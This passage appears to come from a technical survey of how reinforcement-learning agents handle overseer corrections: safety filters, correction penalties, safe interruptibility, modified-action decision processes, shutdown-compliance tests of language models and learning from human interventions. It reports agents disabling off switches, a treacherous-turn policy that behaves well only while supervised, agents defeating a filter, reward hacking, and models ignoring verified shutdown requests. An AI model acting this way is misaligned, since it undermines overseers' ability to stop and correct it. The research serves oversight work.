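In principle, the penalty does not reduce the reward a perfect learner can earn, because any action the filter would substitute is safe and the agent could propose it directly without being penalized. A real learner's proposals scatter around the intended action, so if the best action is right at the limit, some proposals fall outside it and are penalized. The agent then has a reason to keep its distance from the limit, even where the task rewards going up to it.

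A fixed penalty for every correction is simpler, and it improved training in the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues. It needs no measure of distance, so it also works for tool calls. But it still doesn't distinguish a proposal of 1.2 from one of 3.0, so the reward has no slope between them, and the agent can learn only from the drop at the edge of the safe range.

A program that penalizes corrections must record the action the agent proposed. If it stored only the executed action of 1.0, with a penalty of 2.0, the agent would learn to avoid a safe action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that keeps both actions. It trains its policy on the proposed action, with a penalty equal to the plain distance between the two. The system also learns a model of the environment, using the executed action because that is what the environment responded to.

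### Building the correction into the policy

A developer can make the filter the last step of the policy instead of part of the environment. The policy network produces a raw action, and the projection turns it into a safe one. The critic learns the value of safe actions only, so it has no flat region.

The loss of information turns up elsewhere. To improve the network, the training program has to work out how a small change in the raw action would change the value. By the chain rule of calculus, that is

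(effect of the raw action on the safe action) × (effect of the safe action on the value)

In the example with one control, the first factor is 1 when the raw action is between 0 and 1, because the projection doesn't change it. For a raw action of 1.2 or 3.0, the factor is 0 because a small change leaves the safe action at 1.0, so the product is 0 however steep the critic is. With two controls, a raw action of (1.5, 0.4) gives a factor of 0 for the first number and 1 for the second. In general, the gradient (the slope in all directions together) is 0 in directions perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. At a corner, it can be 0 in every direction.

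Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same best achievable value. The designs differ in how reliably an algorithm reaches that value. The flat region in the environment design depends on the critic, which is rarely accurate, being accurate. The zero in the policy design comes from the projection itself, so it remains however well the critic is trained.

A penalty on the reward doesn't fix that zero gradient, so the policy design needs other remedies. One is to add the squared distance between the raw and safe actions directly to the policy's loss. This pulls raw actions back only to the edge of the safe set, and it considers only the current step. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, which learns the total future penalty that follows from each raw action. Its gradient doesn't pass through the projection, so it can steer the policy away from the edge and into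 the interior.

### Four tasks and two algorithms

Markgraf and colleagues compared these designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used two learning algorithms: TD3, whose policy picks one definite action in each state, and A2C, whose policy assigns probabilities to actions. They tried each remedy with w set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and trained every version seven times.

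The researchers prove that A2C updates the agent identically whether the correction is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy, because its critic values states rather than actions. For TD3, these were the average returns with the best w for each remedy. All are negative, and higher is better.

| Task | Filter in environment | With best penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
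|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.52 | −13.23 | −10.52 | −7.47 (second critic) |
| Quadrotor | −49.43 | −42.81 | −66.34 | −44.34 (second critic) |
| Navigation | −34.20 | −32.73 | −51.33 | −26.10 (distance term) |
| Building energy | −16.11 | −18.71 | −26.45 | −12.59 (second critic) |

Without a remedy, the environment design was clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several training runs of the policy design failed to converge, as one would expect if its gradient vanishes. Adding a remedy let the policy design catch up. Scores often varied by ten points or more between runs, so small gaps in the table mean little. In the researchers' statistical tests, one of the two improved policy versions always did at least as well as the environment design with a penalty.

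That improvement required between 3.5 and 12.5 times as much training time, because with the filter in the policy, the program has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at each update. Adding a penalty to the reward took no measurable extra time. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster solvers to narrow the gap, but for now they recommend the plain environment design as a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

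### When penalties hurt

A good weight can be very hard to find. The next table shows the results for the environment design when w was 2, the largest value tested. Correction counts are averages per test episode.

| Task and algorithm | Corrections, no penalty | Corrections, w = 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194.2 | 45.9 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170.0 | 38.7 | −177.1 | −156.4 |
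| Building energy, TD3 | 17.2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01 | 0.0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Navigation, A2C | 56.9 | 100.0 | −19.5 | −56.1 |

The penalty worked as intended on the quadrotor, where staying balanced and staying safe require much the same actions. An agent that needs fewer corrections is therefore usually also flying better.

With the penalty, the building agent stopped needing corrections but ran the building worse. Going close to the limits is sometimes better for electricity costs and comfort, and the penalty discouraged it. On the pendulum, the TD3 agent needed about one correction in a hundred episodes without the penalty, so adding the penalty only interfered with a policy that already worked.

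The strangest result came from the navigation task, where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, so the shortest safe path ran along the edge of what was allowed. With A2C, every weight tested lowered the return, and higher weights also led to more corrections. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing safety against the task, and to how well A2C already did without help.

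Even when a penalty helps, its size matters. A2C's return on the pendulum rose from −177.1 to −24.6 with w at 0.5, but only to −156.4 with w at 2. A developer who tried only the larger value would conclude that penalties barely help.

Krasowski and colleagues also warn more generally about reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The easiest way to avoid corrections may be to do very little. If every edit reduces the payments agent's reward, it might learn to propose small payments that no reviewer bothers to change, leaving suppliers underpaid. Such incentives are one reason some researchers prefer learners that ignore corrections.

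### An earlier comparison of the four records

Before Markgraf and colleagues explained aliasing, the case for penalties was mostly empirical. Krasowski and colleagues had compared the four training records described earlier (naive, adaption penalty, safe action and both) on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a quadrotor. They used five versions of common learning algorithms, with ten training runs each, and two kinds of correction, projection and replacement with a random safe action. The results below are for the quadrotor, the harder task.

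Training on the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both projection and random replacement. It even beat the average of the same algorithms trained without a filter. Training on the proposed action without a penalty did much worse under projection than under random replacement.

Aliasing alone doesn't explain that last difference, because random replacement also treats all unsafe proposals alike. Part of the reason is probably that random replacement makes the agent try actions from all over the safe range, while projection repeatedly executes the same few actions at the edge. Krasowski and colleagues observed that these edge actions often left the agent with very few safe actions at the next step.

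Storing the executed action helped under projection but hurt under random replacement. The researchers suggest that a random substitute is often an action the policy would rarely have chosen, which misleads on-policy algorithms in particular. They recommend storing the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from actions other than their own. Both tasks were fairly simple balancing problems, and the results on navigation and building energy show that the advice does not apply to every task.

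### Crediting the proposal without a penalty

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) return to the plain version of the idea in *FAITH*, where they train a robot's policy on its proposed actions and the unmodified task reward, with no penalty for being corrected. They do this because safety and task performance can pull the policy in opposite directions when both appear in the same objective. FAITH leaves safety entirely to the filter, which is itself a neural network, and trains the policy only for the task.

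The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the robot carries out the corrected version. After a series of such steps, the training program compares the total reward with the expected total. It makes the policy more likely to propose the same actions again if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. The program always adjusts the probability of the proposed action, not the corrected one, and the filter stays fixed during each update.

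Learning through the filter improved both return and safety. On a simulated car that had to circle quickly within limits, FAITH earned a return of 19.20 with no violations. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter and added it only afterwards, the return fell to 8.96 and 1.6% of episodes became unsafe.

Another test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk where it was told while keeping every part of its body out of protected areas. With the filter, it stayed safe in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80.37% without one, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The improvement over older methods was small, since a conventional filter with a well-chosen setting reached 99.71% safety with almost the same return.

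In a harder test, something pushed the robot towards the protected area. FAITH was safe in 85.45% of trials and the best conventional filter in 84.52%, but FAITH's return was about a third lower because the robot would let itself fall away from the area if safety required it.

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem of Oh and colleagues to argue that a perfect filter would make this design optimal wherever safety is achievable. They state explicitly that the result does not guarantee this for their own filter, which is learned and therefore imperfect.

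FAITH's success doesn't show whether correction penalties are needed, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with one. Aliasing also did little harm in at least one of their tasks. In the simplest, a point on a line earned the most reward outside the safe range, so the best safe behaviour was to move right up to the limit. The agent therefore lost no reward when it proposed an excessive action and the filter cut it back to the limit. A task whose best actions lie well inside the limits, like balancing the quadrotor, would be a harder test of learning without a penalty.

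## Crediting the executed action: a learner that ignores being corrected

An agent trained to credit the action it proposed also learns how its overseer responds to its proposals. This helps it work with a fixed filter, but it may also learn ways to reduce corrections, such as disabling an off switch. Some researchers therefore argue that an agent should have no reason to seek, avoid or manipulate corrections. In their view, training should credit the executed action and estimate future reward as if no one will intervene again.

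An agent that ignores corrections in this sense doesn't adapt to the overseer's changes, but it doesn't disobey them either, because they take effect whatever the agent has learned.

Current safety guidance has a similar aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls.

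### A robot that stays out of the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. If each trip counts as one decision, going outside gives an average reward of 0.5. A robot that maximizes its reward will learn to stay inside and sort boxes, although carrying them in is the more important job.

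Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. In each state, the robot follows a mixture of two policies:

executed policy = p × (interruption policy) + (1 − p) × (robot's own policy)

Here p is the probability of an interruption in that state. The interruption policy might stop the robot or move it away from a cliff. This covers fallbacks and short takeovers, but not edits that depend on what the agent proposed.

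An agent is safely interruptible if it can be interrupted repeatedly during learning and still come to choose the actions that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so the best uninterrupted behaviour is also what the designers want.

### What the critic assumes about the next action

Storing the executed action solves only part of the problem. If the robot's record for a rainy day contains "shut down" instead of "carry box", carrying boxes keeps its value of 1. But the critic also has to estimate the value of walking outside, which depends on what the robot does next. Q-learning, the standard method described earlier, uses the best action available outside, which is carrying a box. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action executed there, which half the time was a shutdown, so it gives walking outside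 a lower value. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not.

Their proof for Sarsa uses an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9, or move to the second state for a reward of 1. There it can get a reward of 1 again, unless the overseer forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying put is worth 1.8. If the overseer intervenes at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state, where no one interrupts it.

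"Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change. Its critic uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the overseer allowed that action, so the algorithm learns the same values as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent, which no real computer could run, that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

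### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this work to almost any kind of correction. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the standard model:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

Without an overseer, the probability that action a is executed is the probability that the policy chooses it. With an overseer, it can also depend on the agent's whole policy, as well as on its current proposal. The model can therefore describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity or checks what the agent would do in another situation. It can also describe a damaged motor that carries out commands badly.

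Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own policy the "virtual" policy and the resulting behaviour the "empirical" policy. In their versions of Q-learning and Sarsa, the learner records the executed action. In the filtered decision process of Oh and colleagues, the learner instead records the action it proposed, and the correction is treated as part of the environment.

In an ordinary decision process, several common training objectives lead to the same best policy. Corrections pull them apart:

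| Objective | Example | How it estimates the future | Corrections it takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Compares policies by the total reward they earn | Current and future |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Assumes the best next action | None |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Draws the next action from the agent's policy | None |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Uses the next action executed | Future only |

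Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that get more reward. They treat everything between the policy and its total reward as a black box, so they respond to corrections as they would to anything else that affects reward.

Q-learning's formula does not include the overseer's rule, P_A. The overseer affects which actions the agent gets to try, but not the value of an action once it has been executed. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the best policy for a world without corrections, as long as every action keeps being executed in every state.

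Virtual Sarsa generalizes Safe Sarsa and converges to the same policy. It ignores corrections even though it is on-policy. This corrects the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that Q-learning ignores them because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another.

### Two incentives to avoid correction

An agent can avoid correction by changing its situation or by changing how it appears to the overseer. Langlois and Everitt define an incentive for each:

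- An adversarial state incentive favours policies that lead to situations where corrections are less restrictive. The agent might hide from its overseer or disable an off switch.
- An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that avoid correction at the current step. The agent might choose actions that don't trigger a filter, or training might produce a network that misleadingly appears easy to interpret.

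Reward maximization creates both incentives. Empirical Sarsa creates only the state incentive, because it accounts for corrections at later steps but not at the current one. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter.

An agent can avoid some corrections by no longer proposing unsafe actions, which is what penalties for being corrected are meant to encourage. But the reward alone may not show whether an agent has become safer or has learned to fool its overseer.

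### Three states and a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt's main experiment gives an agent a task that it can do in simulation or in reality. The reward function has a flaw, so exploiting the flaw pays more than completing the task properly:

| | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

The agent first chooses between simulation and reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. If it reaches reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the simulation's flaw, the supervisor replaces the agent's action in reality with "abort".

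Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of ending up in the other setting.

| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
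| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| An honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

When the supervisor stops an attempt to exploit the flaw, Q-learning records "abort" and a reward of −3 instead of the attempt, so the estimated value of exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3. The critic's estimate for choosing reality is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but the agent actually earns −2.6. Training makes this agent worse. It started out completing the task in reality and earning close to 2, because of how the program broke ties.

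Empirical Sarsa learns that reality usually ends in an abort, so it chooses simulation and earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. But it doesn't connect the aborts with its own behaviour in simulation, and it keeps exploiting the flaw there.

Evolution strategies find the policy with the highest reward. This policy completes the task in simulation, which satisfies the supervisor, and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well under supervision so that it can misbehave when the stakes are higher. Selecting for total reward produced this behavior without anyone training the policy to deceive, although it took far more training data than the other methods.

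Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earn the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be the best agents here because they attempt the exploit openly, which lets the overseer see that the reward function is wrong. The argument is strong if someone reads the log and fixes the reward function. If the aborts are automatic and no one looks at them, the agent keeps failing.

### The off switch and the whisky

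The same indifference can be harmful. Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on simplified versions of two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the first, the agent must reach a goal, but a supervisor may stop it on the way unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but the environment then replaces 90% of the agent's chosen actions with random ones, which mostly lead away from the goal.

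| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well on both tasks. Some runs of virtual Sarsa alternated between strategies on the off-switch task, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to how they set the learning rate.

Correcting an agent and damaging it have the same mathematical form, because in both, something replaces the agent's chosen action. After drinking the whisky, a Q-learning agent that chooses to go right but stumbles left records a move left. It learns that moving left is bad, which is true, but not that drinking made it stumble. Crediting the executed action therefore makes a learner ignore damage to itself as well as corrections.

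Even with a human overseer, an agent should sometimes anticipate an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is shut down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. It shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should prepare its unfinished work for it. They leave this problem open and suggest it may need a completely different solution.

### The same algorithm with a different record

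The recorded action determines whether Q-learning ignores or anticipates a correction, so designers can get correct behavior in both grid worlds by choosing which action to store. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the whisky agent recorded the action it chose before the random replacement, Q-learning would treat the stumbling as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky.

The warehouse robot shows how this works, again treating each trip outside as one decision:

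| | Executed action stored | Proposed action stored |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | Carry box, reward 1 | Carry box, reward 1 |
| Rainy day | Shut down, reward 0 | Carry box, reward 0 |
| Learned value of carrying a box | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choice when sorting pays 0.6 | Go outside | Stay inside |

The algorithm, rewards and overseer are the same in both columns. Only one entry in the record differs, and that difference reverses what the robot learns to do.

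A robot with both an overseer and a failing motor needs to learn to work around the motor but not the overseer's edits. Q-learning would do this if the robot's program stored each command after the overseer edited it but before the motor distorted it. This requires developers to decide in advance which changes count as corrections and which as facts about the world.

Recording the agent's proposed action instead of the executed one doesn't work for every overseer. The supervisor in the three-state experiment reacts to what the agent would do in simulation, so a record of what it proposes in reality can't fully explain the abort. Langlois and Everitt note that a correction can be treated as part of the environment only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state.

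When the payments agent's edited payment turns out well, storing the executed action gives the credit to $6,000 and leaves the value of $9,000 unchanged. But if the critic already rated $9,000 higher, the agent may keep proposing it, and the overseer will have to make the same correction every time.

### Where the proofs stop

The convergence proofs require every action to be executed repeatedly in every state, which a reliable safety filter prevents. If the filter always stops a car from driving into a wall, the critic is never trained on the result of doing so and may keep a badly mistaken value for that action. Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of interruption approach 1 slowly, so that the agent still explores. That may be acceptable when the risk is a robot getting wet, but not when a single missed correction could kill someone. Langlois and Everitt add that no general rule for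 choosing actions guarantees enough exploration when an overseer can change them.

Empirical Sarsa's objective also sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the overseer replaces a particular action only if the policy always chooses it. While the policy sometimes chooses other actions, this one looks best, so training makes the policy choose it more often. Once the policy always chooses it, the overseer replaces it and it no longer looks best.

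The results also don't cover policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action. Langlois and Everitt tested the basic version, REINFORCE, with an overseer that favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always proposed the first action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies mostly proposed the worst action, which made the overseer more likely to execute the others, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave fully explaining this behaviour to future work. This gap is important because reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses methods derived from REINFORCE.

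Even the definition is harder to apply with several learners. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interrupting agents may change the joint policy they learn.

Langlois and Everitt inferred the incentives partly from causal diagrams, a method that *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions. It shows that one such diagram can have two interpretations with different safety conclusions, and lists Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications this casts doubt on. The objection weakens conclusions that rest on the diagrams alone, but the convergence proofs and experiments don't depend on the diagrams.

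Kenton and colleagues also note that most trained policies stop adapting once training ends, so the training process, rather than the policy, responds to changes in the environment. The theorems about Q-learning likewise describe what training produces, not how a finished model will respond when it reads that someone has corrected it.

### When the agent knows about the overseer

A language model can read a message telling it to stop, or a note explaining that a reviewer changed its tool call. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that safe interruptibility works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. Hudson instead changes the agent's goal so that the agent has no reason to resist, even if it knows about its overseer.

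The method first gives the agent a free option to refuse any change to its goal, including a shutdown. It then rewards the agent as follows:

new reward = (the value of the action if the agent refuses changes) + (a small bonus if it accepts them)

Suppose an agent is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way, but can make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The detour takes time and has no benefit, since under the first part of the formula the agent can already refuse without penalty. Going straight to the target therefore scores higher, and accepting the request adds the bonus. A simple reward for accepting shutdown might instead lead the agent to go out of its way to trigger requests.

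As in safe interruptibility, the agent plans as if no one will intervene, but the assumption is in its goal instead of its training record. Hudson proves that these goals also give the agent reason to allow overrides partway through an action. The goals worked in grid worlds, and a version written into language models' prompts greatly reduced attempts to hide reasoning from a monitor that could shut the model down. The method depends on a good estimate of what would happen if the agent refused, which may be hard to get outside a grid world.

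Another approach trains agents to be indifferent to how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, also in grid worlds, in which agents learned to show almost no preference between shorter and longer runs while still doing their tasks nearly as well as possible.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximizes its total discounted reward, no single reward function can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. The proof does not directly cover Q-learning trained on executed actions, because that learner doesn't maximize the reward it receives when an overseer intervenes.

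### What happens with language models

The closest extension of Langlois and Everitt's theory to language models is *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025). In it, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy treat a model's suggestion in a group conversation as a proposed action, which the group may reinterpret or disregard. They prove that DPO and IPO, two common methods for training models on human preferences, produce policies that are optimal only if no one modifies the model's actions.

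They then trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters to help simulated groups with a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. The group responded normally in one condition, while in the other its members were told to acknowledge the model's suggestions but not act on them.

| Training method | Fully correct, normal group | Fully correct, suggestions set aside | Partial credit, normal group | Partial credit, suggestions set aside |
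|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

FAAF, a method that trains the model to recognize and address disagreements in the group, did best in both conditions. Nath and colleagues conclude that models trained with DPO or IPO do worse when others can modify their suggestions. The partial-credit scores support this, but the share of fully correct answers rose slightly. The experiment is better evidence for FAAF than for the harm predicted by the theorem.

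Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) argue in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* that standard training leaves models inclined to ignore helpful interventions. In their version of the card puzzle, a partner suggests turning over a card that can't test the rule, and a good collaborator should reject that suggestion but accept a sound one. To train this behaviour, they penalize a model when its response differs from the one it would have given if told that the suggestion wouldn't help. The model still earns reward for solving the task, so useful advice can change its behaviour. An overseer who edits an action often knows something the agent doesn't, and a learner that ignores every correction would lose that information.

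Finished models don't ignore the prospect of being stopped. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and tested seven recent models 63,000 times. The models could check a digital signature to confirm a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

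Some models kept going after confirming the signature, often to finish their work. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, although the message told it to stop. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen.

Obeying every request isn't safe either. The researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. An agent needs to know which corrections come from its overseer, unless the overseer changes the action directly.

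These tests measure how trained models respond to a message. They don't show how the models would have behaved if their training had credited different actions. Software for running agents already produces records that hide an overseer's edit and records that disclose it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a "modify" step that rewrites an agent's action and returns the new version to the agent as if it had been the original. LangChain's default tells the model that a reviewer replaced its call. A developer who later trained a model on the first kind of log would be teaching it from the executed action alone, while the second kind would also tell it that the action had been corrected. No published experiment seems to compare the two.

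## Copying the correction: the edited action as the right answer

An overseer who edits an action also shows the agent what to do instead. When the payments agent proposed $9,000 and the overseer changed it to $6,000, the log recorded a case the agent got wrong, along with the answer of someone who presumably knew better. A developer can train the agent to give that answer next time. This takes only supervised learning, which trains a program on examples with known answers, and requires no reward or critic. The same method works for edited emails and code, where a model is trained to produce the edited version.

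### Learning in situations the agent reaches

The idea comes from robotics, where it solved a problem with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from recordings. The recordings contain only situations the expert got into. A car trained this way may drift towards the kerb, and because good drivers rarely drift, little in its training shows how to get back. It then makes a worse error and ends up in a situation even less like those in the recordings.

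*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast such errors can grow. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. The policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because one early mistake can raise the penalty at every later step. If T is 100 and ε is 0.01, this bound is 100, which is the highest total penalty possible.

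Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in situations the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes step 3 as asking the expert whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. The training loss measures how far the policy is from those answers. A common version is

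loss = the average, over all records (s, a*), of −log π(a* | s)

where a* is the expert's action in state s and π(a* | s) is the probability the policy gives it. The loss is zero if the policy is always certain to choose the expert's action.

Over T steps, DAgger's extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε measures the learner's disagreement with the expert in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 3 and ε is still 0.01, the extra loss over 100 steps is about 3 instead of 100. This advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

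### Letting the person take the controls

In DAgger, people often have to name an action without carrying it out. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people do this badly. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response loses the feedback they use to steer. If control switches at random between the driver and the agent, the car seems to respond late, and the driver overcorrects.

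In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. Only the person's actions while in control become training data. Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning on a simulated road with parked cars, starting each method from the same policy. Policies trained with HG-DAgger had fewer crashes and left the road less often than the others. DAgger's policies also became erratic in later rounds, when the person had control less of the time.

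Many later methods build on HG-DAgger, so most of the evidence concerns short takeovers rather than edits to single actions. An edited action can still contain the agent's mistakes. The payment that went through had the overseer's $6,000 but the agent's wrong account number, so training on the whole call would also teach the agent the wrong number. Counting only the edited field in the loss avoids this, but then the agent learns nothing from the fields the overseer checked and left alone.

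### The mistake usually comes before the correction

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment. It would do better to avoid getting into that position, but the actions that led there came before the driver braked.

Using the final outcome to assign credit has a similar problem. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train robots on attempts that a person may interrupt. If the attempt succeeds after the person intervenes, crediting every step reinforces the mistake that prompted the intervention. If it fails anyway, penalizing every step discourages the person's correction. Their method, HABC, therefore splits each attempt by who was in control and assigns credit or blame for the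 outcome only to the steps after the last correction.

Rewarding the correction itself can also reinforce the mistake before it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a bonus for corrective actions so that it explores in the direction the person showed. An ordinary critic passes this bonus back to earlier steps, so the robot would learn to make mistakes so that it gets corrected. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the step just before the correction gains 0.45 in estimated value, and the step before that gains about 0.41.

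Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns from the task reward alone. The other includes the bonus but takes its view of the future from the first:

value of an action = task reward + bonus + γ × (the task critic's estimate for the next state)

The bonus therefore stays on the corrected step. In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic did worse as the bonus grew.

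| Method | Steps before the correction | The correction | Steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Copied | Not used |
| RLIF | −1 for the last step, 0 for the others | 0 | 0 until the next intervention |
| HABC | No credit for the outcome | Copied, no credit for the outcome | Credit or blame for the outcome |
| Q-OIL | Task reward | Task reward and bonus, lightly copied | Task reward |

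Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot that had to zip up a pencil pouch, put a bottle in a paper bag and fill a snack bag. The starting policy succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of trials. The first phase of HABC training raised these rates to 60%, 78% and 22%, and the best versions from later rounds reached 92%, 88% and 38%. Training the robot to copy an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections made it worse than the starting policy on two of the three tasks, because it skewed training towards the unusual situations in which people intervene. HABC also weights successful steps by how much progress they make, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from dividing up the attempt.

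The length and timing of a correction matter too. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that operators often keep control after the robot has recovered, which fills the training data with situations the policy already handles. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a headset to show the operator the robot's planned movement for the next second and a half, so the operator can step in before an error happens. The policy keeps making plans during the correction. The system pairs each rejected plan with what the operator did from the same position, and trains the policy to favour the operator's version.

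With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70.3% for one type of policy and 76.9% for another, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% for HG-DAgger. Both the timing of the corrections and the training method differed, so either could explain the gain. In a separate comparison, policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on late ones. Late corrections contain a lot of backing up and trying again, and a robot that copies them may do this when nothing has gone wrong.

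### When to correct and which way to move

A correction shows when the robot needed help, roughly which way it should have moved, and exactly how the person moved it. In October 2026, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, tested whether a robot should learn all three. They left its original policy unchanged and trained a small program to add an adjustment:

executed action = original action + gate × adjustment

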